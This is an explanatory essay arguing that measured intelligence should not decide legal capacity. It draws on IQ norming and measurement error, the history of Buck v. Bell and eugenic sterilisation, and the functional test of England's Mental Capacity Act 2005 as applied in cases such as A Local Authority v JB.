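# Why Measured Intelligence Does Not Determine Legal Capacity

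## What legal capacity is and what an IQ score measures

Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and duties, together with the power to exercise them. A person with that power can sign a contract, marry, make a will or refuse an operation, and other people have to treat the choice as valid. Courts in many countries can remove some of this power from an adult who cannot make decisions, and judges and legislators have at times treated low intelligence as reason enough. If a court may override a woman because her intelligence is low, why may it not override anyone who is less intelligent than the judge? Many judges are more intelligent than most of the people who come before them, but hardly anyone thinks this entitles a judge to choose a litigant's spouse or surgeon. The reason depends on what an assessor of capacity should look for and what kind of quantity an intelligence score is.

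### Legal capacity and mental capacity

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) divides legal capacity into legal standing (holding rights) and legal agency (acting on them). A person can have standing but be denied agency. The Committee notes that some countries let disabled people own property but do not always recognise their actions when they buy or sell it. Arguments about how intelligence affects legal capacity are mostly about agency.

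Mental capacity is the ability to make a decision, and it is distinct from legal capacity. It varies from person to person, and the same person's mental capacity varies with the day and the setting. Many legal systems make it a condition of legal agency, so a choice counts in law only if the person had the mental capacity to make it.

English judges presume that an adult has capacity until someone proves otherwise. The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making* (1991), a consultation paper by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that under the common law judges assessed capacity for the particular decision and required "understanding rather than wisdom". A person who understood in broad terms what he was doing and what would probably result was free to decide unwisely. How much he had to understand depended on the transaction. A trivial purchase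 required very little understanding, while giving away one's only valuable asset required a great deal. Marriage required fairly little, because the idea of marriage is simple. A will required more, because the person making it had to recall what he owned and who had a moral claim on it, so the same man could be capable of marrying but not of making a complicated will.

Legal incapacity has not always had much to do with ability of any kind. Married women once lay under it too, whatever they understood.

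### One refusal and three approaches

Suppose a 40-year-old woman with an IQ of 65 has had several painful gallbladder attacks, and her surgeon recommends removing the gallbladder. She refuses, saying she is afraid of the anaesthetic and would rather put up with the pain.

Under the status approach, an assessor decides a person's capacity from their membership of a class, such as a diagnosis, an address or an IQ band. If the rule is that nobody with an IQ below 70 can refuse surgery, the assessor can apply it without meeting the person. The Law Commission accepted such rules where a rough test was enough, as with a voting age of eighteen, but thought them plainly inadequate elsewhere. It gave the example of treating all patients on long-stay geriatric wards as incompetent to make a will.

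An assessor who takes the outcome approach judges her capacity by what she chose. The surgeon thinks her refusal is foolish, so on this approach she lacks capacity. If she had agreed to the operation, probably no one would have questioned her capacity. The Commission cited American and Australian research suggesting that doctors more readily find a patient competent when the patient agrees to treatment. Her IQ plays no part in this reasoning, so a professor who refused the same operation for the same reason would also be found incapable.

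Under the functional approach, the assessor considers what this decision requires and whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Wong, Clare and colleagues (2000), in *The capacity of people with a ‘mental disability’*, add that she must appreciate that the information applies to her. The assessor therefore asks her to explain in her own words what the surgeon wants to do and what may happen if he does not do it. The assessor also checks whether she knows that the gallbladder under discussion is her own and can weigh her fear against the pain. The Commission says the assessor should use plain language, explain again before concluding that she cannot follow, see her more than once and choose a place where she is at ease. If she meets these requirements, her refusal binds the surgeon. If she does not, someone else may have to decide. Her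 IQ score of 65 may have prompted the assessment, but it does not determine the result. Parliament later wrote the functional approach into the Mental Capacity Act 2005.

These approaches answer the question about the court differently. Nothing in the status approach stops a legislature that draws the line at an IQ of 70 from drawing it at 85 or 100. The outcome approach is worse, because anyone who disagrees with the court about what is wise could be found to lack capacity. Only the functional approach gives a principled reason for not interfering with the less intelligent litigant, because the assessor compares the person's abilities with what the decision requires, regardless of how intelligent the judge is.

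The Law Commission recognised a weakness in the functional approach, which does not specify how much understanding is enough. A doctor could require a patient to understand every technical detail of an operation before she could refuse it, a standard few people except surgeons would meet. He could also judge her reasoning irrational because he does not share her values, which amounts to the outcome approach. The functional approach protects patients only if ordinary people can reach the required level of understanding, and some further principle is needed to keep it at that level.

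English law was also inconsistent about capacity in 1991. Doctors could detain a patient in hospital because of a diagnosis and a need for treatment, even if the patient fully understood the choice. A criminal statute treated women with "severe impairment of intelligence and social functioning" as unable to consent to sex, although the Commission said some of them could give real consent. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has since rejected the functional approach, along with the status and outcome approaches. It argued that assessors apply the functional approach in a way that discriminates against disabled people, and that the approach assumes one person can accurately judge what goes on in another's mind.

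### How a test produces a score

An IQ score compares a person's answers with those of a group called the norming sample. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* (Winter, Trudel and Kaufman, 2024) describes how the publisher built the current edition of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), the most widely used adult test. Between February 2023 and January 2024, examiners tested a norming sample of 2,020 Americans aged 16 to 90, whose mix of age, sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched census figures. The full-scale IQ comes from seven subtests, including defining words, copying designs with blocks and putting digits in sequence.

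The raw points mean little in themselves. The publisher works out where each total falls among people of the same age, and then maps that position onto a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. On a bell-shaped curve about 68 percent of people lie within one standard deviation of the mean, between 85 and 115. A score of 70 lies two standard deviations down:

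100 − (2 × 15) = 70

About 2.3 percent of people score below 70. The woman with the gallstones scored 65, and about 1 percent of people score below that.

An IQ score is a rank, not an amount of ability. We can't tell from a runner's placing of 98th out of 100 whether she ran fast or slowly, and a person with an IQ of 140 does not have twice as much of anything as a person with an IQ of 70. If everyone's reasoning ability doubled overnight and the publisher then renormed the test, the mean would again be 100 and about 2.3 percent of people would again score below 70. A law that withdrew rights from people scoring below 70 would still withdraw them from the same share of adults, however able those adults became.

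The woman needs enough understanding to grasp what gallbladder removal involves, and her IQ rank cannot establish whether she has it. Her rank is still evidence, because people near the bottom of the distribution are more likely to struggle with a new and complicated explanation. But that evidence is weakest for low scores, where the legal stakes are highest. The publisher tested 180 people in each age band up to age 69, and a band of that size would contain, on average, only four people with an IQ below 70.

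### The margin of error

The same person will not get the same score every time. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a death penalty case in which Florida had treated 70 as a fixed line, listed some of the reasons: the test taker's health, practice on earlier tests, the examiner's manner, judgment calls in the scoring and lucky guesses. Psychologists express the usual size of this wobble as the standard error of measurement (SEM), the typical distance between a person's score on one test and the average she would get over many. They calculate it from the test's reliability, a figure that would be 1 if the test were perfectly consistent:

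SEM = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

With a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.96, the standard error of measurement (SEM) is 15 × 0.2, or 3 points. For a score of 72, the 68 percent confidence interval is about one SEM either side, or 69 to 75, and the 95 percent interval is about two, or 66 to 78. The true score could therefore quite easily be below 70. This remains possible with a more precise test. The previous edition of the WAIS had an average SEM of 2.16, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 68 to 76 for the same score.

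The interval covers only chance errors. As the U.S. Supreme Court has pointed out, if the test is flawed, or examiners give it wrongly in the same way each time, a person can repeatedly get nearly the same wrong score. Out-of-date norms produce this kind of error.

### The Flynn effect

Raw performance on intelligence tests rose from one generation to the next through the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, put the rise at about 3 IQ points a decade. Because an IQ score ranks a person against the test's norming sample, someone who takes an old test is compared with an earlier, lower-performing group and gets a higher score than she would under current norms. When the publisher renorms the test, it resets the mean to 100, and the same performance then gets a lower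 score.

Winter and colleagues tabulate one comparison in which this happened close to 70. Examiners gave two successive editions of the WAIS, about a month apart, to 49 adults with either mild intellectual disability or borderline intellectual functioning. The adults averaged 68.6 on the older edition and 65.5 on the newer. A person in such a group who scored 72 on the older edition could expect about 69 on the newer one, and would have fallen below 70 without any change in ability.

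According to Science News' *IQ Yo-Yo*, the psychologist Tomoe Kanaya and her colleagues found that American schools placed fewer and fewer children in the category then called mental retardation as an IQ test aged, and that the numbers jumped when a new edition arrived. *Longitudinal IQ Trends in Children Diagnosed with Emotional Disturbance*, a study of special education records from nine school districts, found that scores dropped substantially among children who moved from an older edition to a newer one, but rose slightly among those who took the same edition again. This difference is hard to explain by changes in the children and suggests that the switch to a new edition caused the drop.

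Psychologists can correct a score for old norms only if they know how fast the norms go out of date. The usual correction, recommended by the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), subtracts 0.3 points for each year since the test was normed. Winter and colleagues doubt that this rate still fits. When 186 people took both the 2008 and the 2024 editions of the WAIS, the average gap was 1.9 points, or 1.2 points a decade. For a score of 72 on norms fifteen years old, the traditional rate gives a corrected score of 67.5 and the newer rate gives 70.2. The newer rate is also uncertain, because the publisher cut the subtests used for the full-scale score from ten to seven between those editions, which may account for some of the apparent slowdown. An average rate may also be wrong for people near the bottom of the range. Winter and colleagues cite Platt and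 colleagues (2019), who tested more than 10,000 American adolescents on abstract reasoning and found that scores fell by 4.9 points a decade among those below 70 but rose among the highest scorers.

Researchers also disagree about what exactly has risen. Giangrande and colleagues analysed the scores of 1,187 children in Louisville, Kentucky, on three editions of the children's Wechsler test between 1957 and 1999. The gains on each subtest did not track how closely it reflects general ability, the common factor behind performance on all of them. Scores rose more than that factor would predict on non-verbal subtests and less on verbal ones. It is therefore unclear how much people became more intelligent in general and how much they got better at particular kinds of puzzle.

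### Diagnosing intellectual disability

Clinicians diagnose intellectual disability from more than an IQ score. AAIDD's *Defining Criteria for Intellectual Disability* requires significant limitations in intellectual functioning, significant limitations in adaptive behaviour, and an origin before the age of 22. AAIDD treats an IQ score of around 70, or as high as 75, as an indication of a significant limitation in intellectual functioning. Many statutes and clinicians had used an age limit of 18 before AAIDD (2021) announced the change to 22 with the twelfth edition of its manual.

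Adaptive functioning is how well a person handles the demands of daily life, and clinicians sort it into conceptual, social and practical skills. Conceptual skills include reading and handling money and time. Social skills include following rules and not being easily fooled, and practical skills include washing, travelling, holding a job and keeping to a schedule. Clinicians assess these skills with standardised scales and by interviewing family members, teachers and carers. The American Psychiatric Association, whose diagnostic manual DSM-5-TR is the other main authority in the United States, looks for a result at least two standard deviations below the norm here too. It no longer requires a specific IQ score, because subtest results can differ so much that the total misrepresents the person. Marazzi, Williams and Ji note in *Intellectual Disability (Intellectual Developmental Disorder)*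 that the manual also does not grade the severity of the disability by IQ.

The American Psychiatric Association estimates that about 1 percent of the population has an intellectual disability, less than half the share who score below 70 on a freshly normed test. The adaptive criterion probably explains part of the gap, but the same source gives 2 to 3 percent for children in rich countries, so the figure also depends heavily on whom clinicians find and count. The woman who refused surgery might not meet the criteria. If she holds down a job, pays her rent and travels to her appointments on her own, a clinician could well decide not to diagnose her at an IQ of 65. If she did meet the criteria, the diagnosis would help identify the support she needs, which AAIDD regards as the main reason for making it. A court that inferred from the diagnosis that she could not refuse the operation would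 be applying the status approach.

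## Buck v. Bell: when a mental-age score decided a person's rights

In the early twentieth century, officials in the United States and Britain took rights away from people because they were classed as mentally deficient. The category was much older than intelligence testing, but in the United States a test often determined who was placed in it. In the best-documented example, Buck v. Bell, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise a young woman whose mental age a doctor had put at nine.

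### Idiocy at common law

English judges recognised a class of people without legal agency centuries before anyone measured intelligence. An idiot, or natural fool, was a person who had lacked understanding since birth, and royal officials tested for this with practical questions. *Law and Mental Competency in Late Medieval England* (Buhrer, 2014) reconstructs the examination of Emma de Beston before a jury in Lincoln in 1383. Her examiners asked how old she was, how many days there were in a week, how many shillings made forty pence, and whether she would rather have forty pence or twenty silver groats, which were worth eighty pence. The jury found her answers unsatisfactory, and her uncle, Philip Wyth, received custody of her and her property.

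In 1534 the lawyer Anthony Fitzherbert set out the lasting form of the legal test for idiocy, under which an idiot was someone who could not count twenty pence, name his father or mother, or tell his own age. Brydall repeated this in *Non compos mentis* (1700) and listed signs that a person was not an idiot, such as learning to read, measuring cloth or naming the days of the week. An idiot could not contract, marry or make a will. But a man dull enough that his neighbours might fairly call him a dunce could make a will if he understood what a will was. The threshold was so low that most people of limited intelligence were above it.

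William Blackstone explains in his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1765) that if a jury of twelve found a man an idiot from birth, the king could hold his land and take its profits until the man died, but had to supply his needs and return the land to his heirs. A lunatic had lost his reason and might recover it, so the king held his property in trust and kept none of the profits. The Crown sold the custody of idiots, which gave other people a motive to have someone declared one. Emma de Beston's supporters alleged that her uncle wanted her goods to pay his debts, and a royal document issued a month after he gained custody supports their claim.

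Blackstone also reports that when a jury found a man to be a spendthrift and not an idiot, the court left him alone. Roman law would have given him a guardian, but Blackstone thought that unsuited to a nation whose people claimed the freedom to use their property as they pleased. English law had therefore rejected the outcome approach for spendthrifts long before the approach had a name.

The counting test was a poor guide to ability, as the physician John Elliotson complained in 1839. He had met idiots who could count past twenty and clear-headed people who could hardly keep their own accounts. Wharton, in *Lunatics Drunkards And Spendthrifts*, quotes Lord Tenterden's view in Ball v. Mannin that someone able to learn the alphabet was no idiot in law but might still be incapable of executing a deed. Justice Clarence Thomas drew on the old legal category of idiot as recently as 2026, in the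 death penalty case Hamm v. Smith.

### Mental age and Goddard's classes

The French psychologist Alfred Binet, working with Théodore Simon, replaced these rough questions with a graded scale. He found out what ordinary children could do at each age and chose about five tasks for each year. A three-year-old could point to his nose, eyes and mouth and repeat two digits. A four-year-old could repeat three digits and say which of two lines was longer. A person's mental age was the highest age whose tasks he could pass, so an adult who passed the tasks for nine-year-olds but not those for older children had a mental age of nine.

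Henry Goddard, who directed research at a training school for "feeble-minded" children in Vineland, New Jersey, brought the scale to the United States. In 1910 he reported the results for nearly 400 residents in the *Journal of Psycho-Asthenics*. None had a mental age above twelve. He proposed "idiot" as the technical term for people with a mental age of one or two, "imbecile" for three to seven, and "moron", which he coined from the Greek for foolish, for eight to twelve. Goddard most wanted the public to notice the last group, because schools were full of such children and teachers were trying to make them normal.

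Goddard checked the scale against what the residents could do. On average, those with a mental age of two took 150 seconds to fit ten blocks into a board, and those with a mental age of twelve took 13. He also read the lists of names to the staff, who ended up accepting every placement, although they already knew the test results. But when he compared mental age with daily work, Goddard found that a resident aged forty with a mental age of seven could do as much work, and do it as well, as one aged twenty with a mental age of ten. He had to leave out everyone over twenty to get a clear relation between mental age and work.

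An eighteen-year-old woman with a mental age of nine has had twice as long as a nine-year-old to learn how to live, and Goddard's own data showed that the extra years made a difference. Yet calling her mentally nine suggests that a court should treat her like a child of nine, who cannot marry or make contracts.

Psychologists also turned mental age into a ratio. Eugenics Archive gives the formula, which preceded the rank-based IQ scores in use today:

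intelligence index = (mental age ÷ actual age) × 100

The formula divides mental age by actual age, so it works badly for adults, whose mental age stops rising. Carrie Buck's mother, Emma, was 52 and tested at a mental age of seven years and eleven months, which gives an index of 15. Testers usually avoided this problem by counting every adult as sixteen, which raises her index to 49 without any change in her test result.

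### The Virginia statute and the test case

Albert Priddy, superintendent of the Virginia Colony for Epileptics and Feebleminded, had been sterilising women for years on the pretext of treating pelvic disease. When a patient sued him, Priddy won, but the judge warned him to stop until the law changed. His friend Aubrey Strode, a former state senator, then drafted a sterilisation statute based partly on a model law by the eugenicist Harry Laughlin. Eugenicists held that heredity caused poverty, crime and mental deficiency, and that the state should therefore control who had children. The legislature passed Strode's bill in March 1924, when Virginia was short of money and its institutions were full.

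According to the text in Encyclopedia Virginia, the statute allowed the board of a state institution to have an inmate sterilised if it found that she was "insane, idiotic, imbecile, feeble-minded or epileptic" and would probably pass the condition on. The board also had to find that the operation would not harm her general health and would promote her welfare and society's. No one had to ask whether she understood the operation or wanted it. In the preamble to the *Virginia Sterilization Act of 3/20/1924*, the legislators reasoned that many inmates could support themselves outside the institution if they could not have children. They were therefore authorising the sterilisation of people they thought able to live and work in the community.

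Priddy chose Carrie Buck, aged eighteen, to test the law. She had given birth to a daughter, Vivian, while unmarried, and her mother, Emma, already lived at the Colony. In his *Statement of Evidence before Board of Directors* (1924), Priddy put Carrie's mental age at nine, in the "lowest grade Moron class", and called her a moral delinquent. At the trial he moved her up to the middle grade. Both women counted as morons under Virginia's bands. Goddard's original bands would have left Carrie in the low grade and classed Emma as an imbecile, because her mental age was one month below the moron range.

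Eight people from around Carrie Buck's home town, two Virginia doctors (one of them Priddy) and a eugenicist testified for the Colony in November 1924. Laughlin, who had never met Carrie, sent a deposition. The extract reproduced in The New Atlantis (2013) gives Emma's test result and describes Carrie as having a record of "immorality, prostitution, and untruthfulness". Laughlin had taken these statements from a letter by Priddy. A Red Cross social worker said that Vivian, then seven months old, was "not quite normal". Binet's scale began with tasks for three-year-olds, so it could not have measured her.

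### The Supreme Court's reasoning

The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Buck v. Bell* because Priddy had died and John Bell had replaced him at the Colony. The Court upheld the statute by eight votes to one in May 1927. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes (1927) first addressed procedure and saw no failure of due process, because Carrie Buck had received notice, a guardian, a hearing and appeals.

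Holmes also had to decide whether the state could order sterilization at all. He accepted the lower court's findings that Buck was feeble-minded and would probably have children like herself, and said of these grounds that "if they exist, they justify the result". He reasoned that because the state could call on its best citizens to die in war, it could demand a smaller sacrifice from people who "sap the strength of the State". He also thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was "broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes". He then wrote his best-known sentence: "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

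Buck's lawyer also argued that the law was unequal because it applied only to people in institutions. Holmes replied that a legislature may start with the cases within its reach, and that releasing sterilised inmates would make room for others. Justice Pierce Butler dissented without giving reasons.

Holmes's comparisons to vaccination and conscription are both weak. Vaccination protects a person from disease without taking away any ability, whereas the operation permanently removed Carrie Buck's ability to have children. Conscripts are at least chosen because they are fit to fight, and the state does not justify conscription by calling them worthless. Holmes also never considered whether Buck could decide about the operation for herself. His opinion does not mention her mental age, but that score had classed her as "feeble-minded", and the judges then reasoned about the class.

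Bell sterilised Carrie Buck on 19 October 1927. Surgeons in Virginia sterilised more than 8,300 inmates under the law, the last in 1972. Across the country, surgeons sterilised more than 60,000 people.

### What historians found

In *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, Lombardo (1985) used school registers, private letters and the Colony's minutes to show that most of what the courts accepted about Carrie Buck was wrong. She had attended school for five years and reached the sixth grade, where most pupils are eleven or twelve. In her second-to-last year, a teacher described her as "very good" in conduct and lessons. This record is hard to reconcile with a mental age of nine at eighteen. Her daughter Vivian once made her school's honour roll before dying of an infectious disease at eight.

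Carrie Buck later said she became pregnant when her foster mother's nephew raped her. Her foster parents, the Dobbses, petitioned to commit her when she was about seven months pregnant. They said she had had a mental peculiarity since birth, although she had come to them at three or four, and they contradicted themselves about whether she had epilepsy. They told Priddy they would gladly take her back once she was sterile.

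Buck's lawyer, Irving Whitehead, was a boyhood friend of Strode and a former director of the Colony who had approved Priddy's earlier sterilisations. He called no witnesses. After losing in Virginia's highest court, he and Strode told the Colony's board, his client's opponent, that the case was in "admirable shape" for the Supreme Court. Lombardo concludes that Whitehead intended to lose, and the board's minutes make any other explanation difficult to accept.

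Lombardo also argues that Priddy selected Buck mainly because she was poor and an unmarried mother. Priddy's own testimony supports this, since he told the court that the Colony could place perhaps half of its brighter young women as domestic servants and that only the risk of pregnancy prevented it. He already disapproved of Buck, and the test gave him a scientific label for her without showing that she was unable to run her life.

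After the operation the Colony sent her out to do housework. Undark's *In the Letters of an ‘Imbecile,’ the Sham, and Shame, of Eugenics* (2017) reports that she wrote to Bell repeatedly asking for her release, and that he did not discharge her until 1930. She married, sang in a church choir and read a great deal until her death in 1983.

### Britain's Mental Deficiency Act 1913

The Mental Deficiency Act 1913 created similar classes for England and Wales without relying on a score: idiots, imbeciles, feeble-minded persons and moral imbeciles. It defined an idiot as someone unable to guard against common physical dangers, and an imbecile as someone incapable of managing himself or his affairs. A feeble-minded person needed care, supervision and control for his own protection or that of others. A moral imbecile had a permanent mental defect and vicious or criminal tendencies that punishment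 did not deter.

Officials could not confine an adult solely for belonging to one of the classes. They needed a further ground, such as neglect, a criminal conviction or, for a woman, receiving poor relief while pregnant with or giving birth to an illegitimate child. An official could then seek an order sending the person to an institution or placing them under a guardian. A woman in Carrie Buck's position would have been at risk of such an order in England too, though not of compulsory sterilisation, which Parliament never authorised. The Act remained in force until the Mental Health Act 1959 replaced it.

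The British definitions took a status approach even though they did not use a score. They referred to what a person could manage, so they look closer to the functional approach than a mental age does, but they described her life as a whole. Once a doctor and a magistrate had applied the label, she could lose control over all of it.

### A bad measurement or a bad inference

Critics can object to Virginia's sterilisation of Carrie Buck on two separate points. They can argue that the measurement was bad, since Buck was not feeble-minded and a competent examiner, with an honest lawyer watching, would have found this out. They can also reject Holmes's inference that the grounds, if they existed, justified the result, and argue that even if Buck had been feeble-minded, the state would not have been entitled to sterilise her.

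Carrie's story makes the first criticism so persuasive that the second is easy to overlook. Her mother, Emma Buck, is the harder case. Lombardo found few records of her and nothing that clearly refutes her score, and he allows that she may have been what Priddy said she was. If so, a critic who objects only to bad measurement has no argument in her defense. Lombardo warns readers not to take his argument as approval of surgery on people whom the law might have described correctly.

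The eugenicists were also badly wrong about how mental deficiency passes from parent to child, but this, like the errors in measurement, was a factual error that better science could in principle correct. An objection based on these errors weakens as the science improves, and with a perfectly accurate test and a reliable forecast it would disappear, leaving Holmes's argument untouched. The objection to the inference would remain, because it concerns what other people may do to someone because of a low score.

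Later law on capacity and sterilisation has mostly adopted the second criticism. Virginia repealed the 1924 statute in 1974 and had removed the last eugenic wording from its code by 1981. Under the replacement rule, according to the University of Vermont's history of the programme, a court must find that the particular person cannot give informed consent, needs contraception, can use no other method and will never be able to raise a child. A mental age of nine proves none of these. The rule still permits sterilisation without consent, so it does not protect everyone, but a better intelligence test would not extend its protection to more people. American death penalty law is an exception, since judges still use the score and argue about its accuracy.

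The Supreme Court has never overruled Buck v. Bell or held that Holmes's inference was wrong, so the case remains a precedent. In Skinner v. Oklahoma (1942), the Court struck down a law for sterilising certain repeat offenders and treated having children as a basic right. But the justices objected that the law spared embezzlers and not thieves, and they distinguished Buck instead of rejecting it. A federal court in Virginia declined to reopen the constitutional question in 1981. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 now restricts discrimination by states, and a state that tried to revive the 1924 programme would very probably lose in court. Judges treat the decision as an embarrassment. In Klaassen v. Trustees of Indiana University, a recent dispute over compulsory vaccination, the court called it "rather infamous".

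## The Mental Capacity Act 2005: testing the decision, not the intelligence

The Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs how courts, doctors and social workers in England and Wales decide whether a person aged 16 or over can make a particular decision. Its test does not mention intelligence. An assessor asks whether the person can handle the information needed for that decision, and must try to help them do so before concluding that they cannot.

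### Why the Law Commission rejected status and outcome

By the 1990s English law had a long history of status rules. The Law Commission gave the example of the Lunacy Act 1890, under which officials automatically took control of certain detained patients' property without asking what those patients could manage. Parliament ended this in 1959, but it also abolished the Crown's ancient power over incapable adults and replaced it only for property and money. As a result, nobody had clear authority to make personal decisions for an adult who could not make them.

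The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision Making: A New Jurisdiction* (1993) reported on its consultation about how to fill the gap. A large majority of respondents supported the functional approach, but they complained that the existing tests were neither clear nor widely understood. They also wanted a test that could deal with partial or fluctuating capacity. A status rule cannot do that, because a man with dementia who is lucid in the morning and confused by the evening has the same diagnosis all day.

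In its 1995 final report, the Commission rejected the status approach because it conflicted with the aim of encouraging people to make every decision they are capable of making. It criticised the outcome approach because it "penalises individuality and demands conformity". Both objections would hold even if diagnoses and test scores were accurate. The Commission recommended a single statute with a code of practice, as *Mental incapacity: implications of the Law Commission report* explained to psychiatrists. Parliament passed such a statute in 2005, and it came fully into force in October 2007.

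### The principles in section 1

Under section 1, an assessor must assume that a person has capacity unless someone proves otherwise. Judges already presumed capacity before the Act, but Harding (2018) notes in *Mental Capacity Act 2005* that this presumption applied mainly to medical decisions. It did not clearly cover people whose capacity was in doubt because of mental illness or a developmental disability, who probably needed it most. The burden of proof now lies on whoever alleges incapacity, so the surgeon would have to show that the woman who refused gallbladder surgery more likely than not lacks capacity.

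Officials cannot use the presumption of capacity to avoid investigating doubts about it. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026) reports the case of T, whose care needs Haringey council had assessed without assessing his capacity. The first judge approved because T was entitled to the presumption and she or he saw no cause for concern. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in 2026. Lord Justice Baker held that whenever there is reason to doubt a person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council finishes assessing the person's needs. One of his reasons was that a council has to respect an adult's refusal of a needs assessment only if the adult has the capacity to refuse. A council that presumed capacity could accept a refusal from someone who did not understand what he was refusing.

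Nobody may treat a person as unable to make a decision until all practicable steps to help her do so have failed. This duty applies to even the gravest decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, the 'support principle' and assisted dying* (2026) points out that an assisted dying bill before Parliament in September 2026 would include the same duty. Professionals would then be legally required to help a terminally ill person with a learning disability gain the capacity to decide to end her own life. Some members of Parliament may welcome that, while others may fear that helping her decide could become steering her towards one answer. The same difficulty can arise with smaller decisions, because the more a helper explains, the harder it is for the assessor to tell whether the reasoning is the person's own.

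Section 1 also prevents an assessor from finding incapacity merely because a decision is unwise. In *A Local Authority v JB*, Lord Stephens explained for the Supreme Court that a person with capacity has the right to decide unwisely and suffer the consequences, and may become more independent by learning from them. That right depends on capacity, so an odd choice can still be a reason to look more closely at whether the person understood it.

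### The test in sections 2 and 3

Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity in relation to a matter if they cannot make a decision about it for themselves because of an impairment or disturbance in the way their mind or brain works. The impairment can be temporary, so a patient with delirium may lack capacity on Monday and regain it by Thursday.

Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if they fail any one of four requirements: understanding the relevant information, retaining it, using or weighing it, and communicating a choice. Parliament made these requirements easier to meet than they sound. A person who can follow an explanation only in simple language or pictures can still meet the first. They need to retain the information only for a short period, so someone who has forgotten the conversation by evening may still have made a valid decision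 at noon. They can communicate their choice by speech, sign language or any other means.

The impairment requirement protects people who decide badly for other reasons. A healthy man who cannot follow his mortgage agreement because he never learned percentages does not lack capacity under the Act, and neither does someone who simply reasons slowly. But the requirement also partly retains the status approach, because if two people understand the same contract equally poorly, a court can override only the one with an impairment. Bartlett (2022), in *Towards the Next Generation of Law*, notes that the argument that capacity law is itself discriminatory has developed entirely since the Commission's 1995 report.

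Under section 2(3), an assessor cannot find incapacity merely because of a person's age or appearance, or because of a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. For example, according to the explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005), an assessor should not assume that a person with a learning difficulty is incapable of deciding where to live. An English court could not treat the class a person's mental age puts her in as settling what others can do to her, as the Virginia courts did with Carrie Buck. But the word "merely" means that a very low score remains evidence, which an assessor may consider alongside what the person can explain.

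### The order of the questions

The Act's Code of Practice, which professionals must take into account, told assessors to begin with the impairment. An assessor who begins there already has a reason to expect failure when she turns to what the person understands. The Supreme Court put the questions in the opposite order in *A Local Authority v JB* [2021] UKSC 52. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v JB*, a summary by barristers who specialise in capacity law, sets out Lord Stephens's reasoning. An assessor should take these steps:

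1. Identify the precise decision the person has to make.
2. Identify the information relevant to that decision, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option.
3. Ask whether the person can understand, retain, and use or weigh that information, and communicate a choice.
4. Only if he cannot, ask whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause.

JB was an autistic man who wanted sexual relationships with women. According to the expert evidence, he could not understand or weigh the fact that a partner has to consent. The first judge, Roberts J, described the decision as whether to consent to sex, and held that the other person's consent was not relevant information. The Court of Appeal described it as whether to engage in sex, because JB would be the one initiating it, which made the other person's consent plainly relevant. In *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), all five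 UK Supreme Court justices agreed with the Court of Appeal. The wording of the decision in step 1 therefore largely determined the outcome for JB, before his understanding was assessed. Because nobody can agree to sex on another person's behalf, a finding of incapacity would amount to a ban.

### Relevant information

The Law Commission had recognised that a functional test leaves open how much understanding is enough. Lord Stephens set a limit by saying that courts must not require a person whose capacity is in doubt to foresee more consequences than people with full capacity do when making the same decision. JB had to understand that his partner must be able to consent and must in fact consent throughout. He did not have to understand the ways a prosecutor can prove that consent was absent, because hardly anyone thinks about those before having sex. The information a person must understand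 also depends on the facts. The risk of pregnancy, for example, is irrelevant to a decision about sex with someone of the same sex.

Roberts J was concerned that people without impairments face the criminal law after they act, whereas JB had to pass a test beforehand. Lord Stephens answered that anyone having sex must think about whether the other person is consenting, so JB faced no special standard. He also relied on the need to protect other people and JB himself. His answer shows that the test's content was the same for everyone, but it does not address the fact that only people with a suspected impairment have to take it.

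The 2025 appeal *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* shows how a court can set the standard too high. CT was a man in his fifties with a childhood brain injury, epilepsy, addictions and a long history of sleeping on the streets. He was in a psychiatric hospital, and the decision was whether to stay or leave and become homeless again. Most of the doctors who assessed him thought he lacked capacity, while the social workers thought he had it.

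The trial judge, Judge Beckley, adopted a list of 13 items of relevant information from a recent assessment. CT had to understand, among other things:

- where he was and how he had come to be there
- that he had several medical problems and could die if he kept refusing treatment
- that he could not leave the ward without an escort
- that his social worker was looking for somewhere else for him to live, and that refusing care might prolong his stay
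- that a new home would probably forbid alcohol and illegal drugs
- what the risks of living on the street were.

This list is quite long, but an ordinary person could understand all of it if someone explained it. Beckley then added to the list the fact that CT had mental impairments that created care needs and affected his decisions. He found that CT could not weigh this fact, and concluded that CT lacked capacity.

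Theis (2025), in *Re CT (Capacity)*, allowed the appeal because the added item made the test too demanding and the reasoning circular. The reasoning was that CT could not weigh the effect of his impairment because of that impairment, and almost anyone with a cognitive impairment could fail on the same ground. Beckley had also merged the two questions that the Supreme Court separated in *JB*, by including the impairment in the relevant information. He had not explained why he preferred the doctors' assessments to more recent ones by social workers. CT had told one of the social workers that he could no longer live on the street because he could not do anything without help. This is good evidence that CT understood the main risk, whatever he thought of his diagnoses. Theis did not find that CT had capacity, but returned the case to Beckley.

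The charity Mind, which intervened, cited an earlier ruling that the relevant information should focus on the "salient details" of the decision. The woman who refused gallbladder surgery would not need to know how bile ducts work or accept that her low IQ affects her reasoning.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* describes Theis's ruling on insight as a companion to a Court of Appeal ruling on belief from the year before. The Court of Appeal held that disbelieving her doctors does not automatically mean that a patient lacks capacity, although it may be evidence that she cannot use or weigh what they tell her. Without these rulings, an assessor could make agreement with professionals a condition of capacity and so return to the outcome approach.

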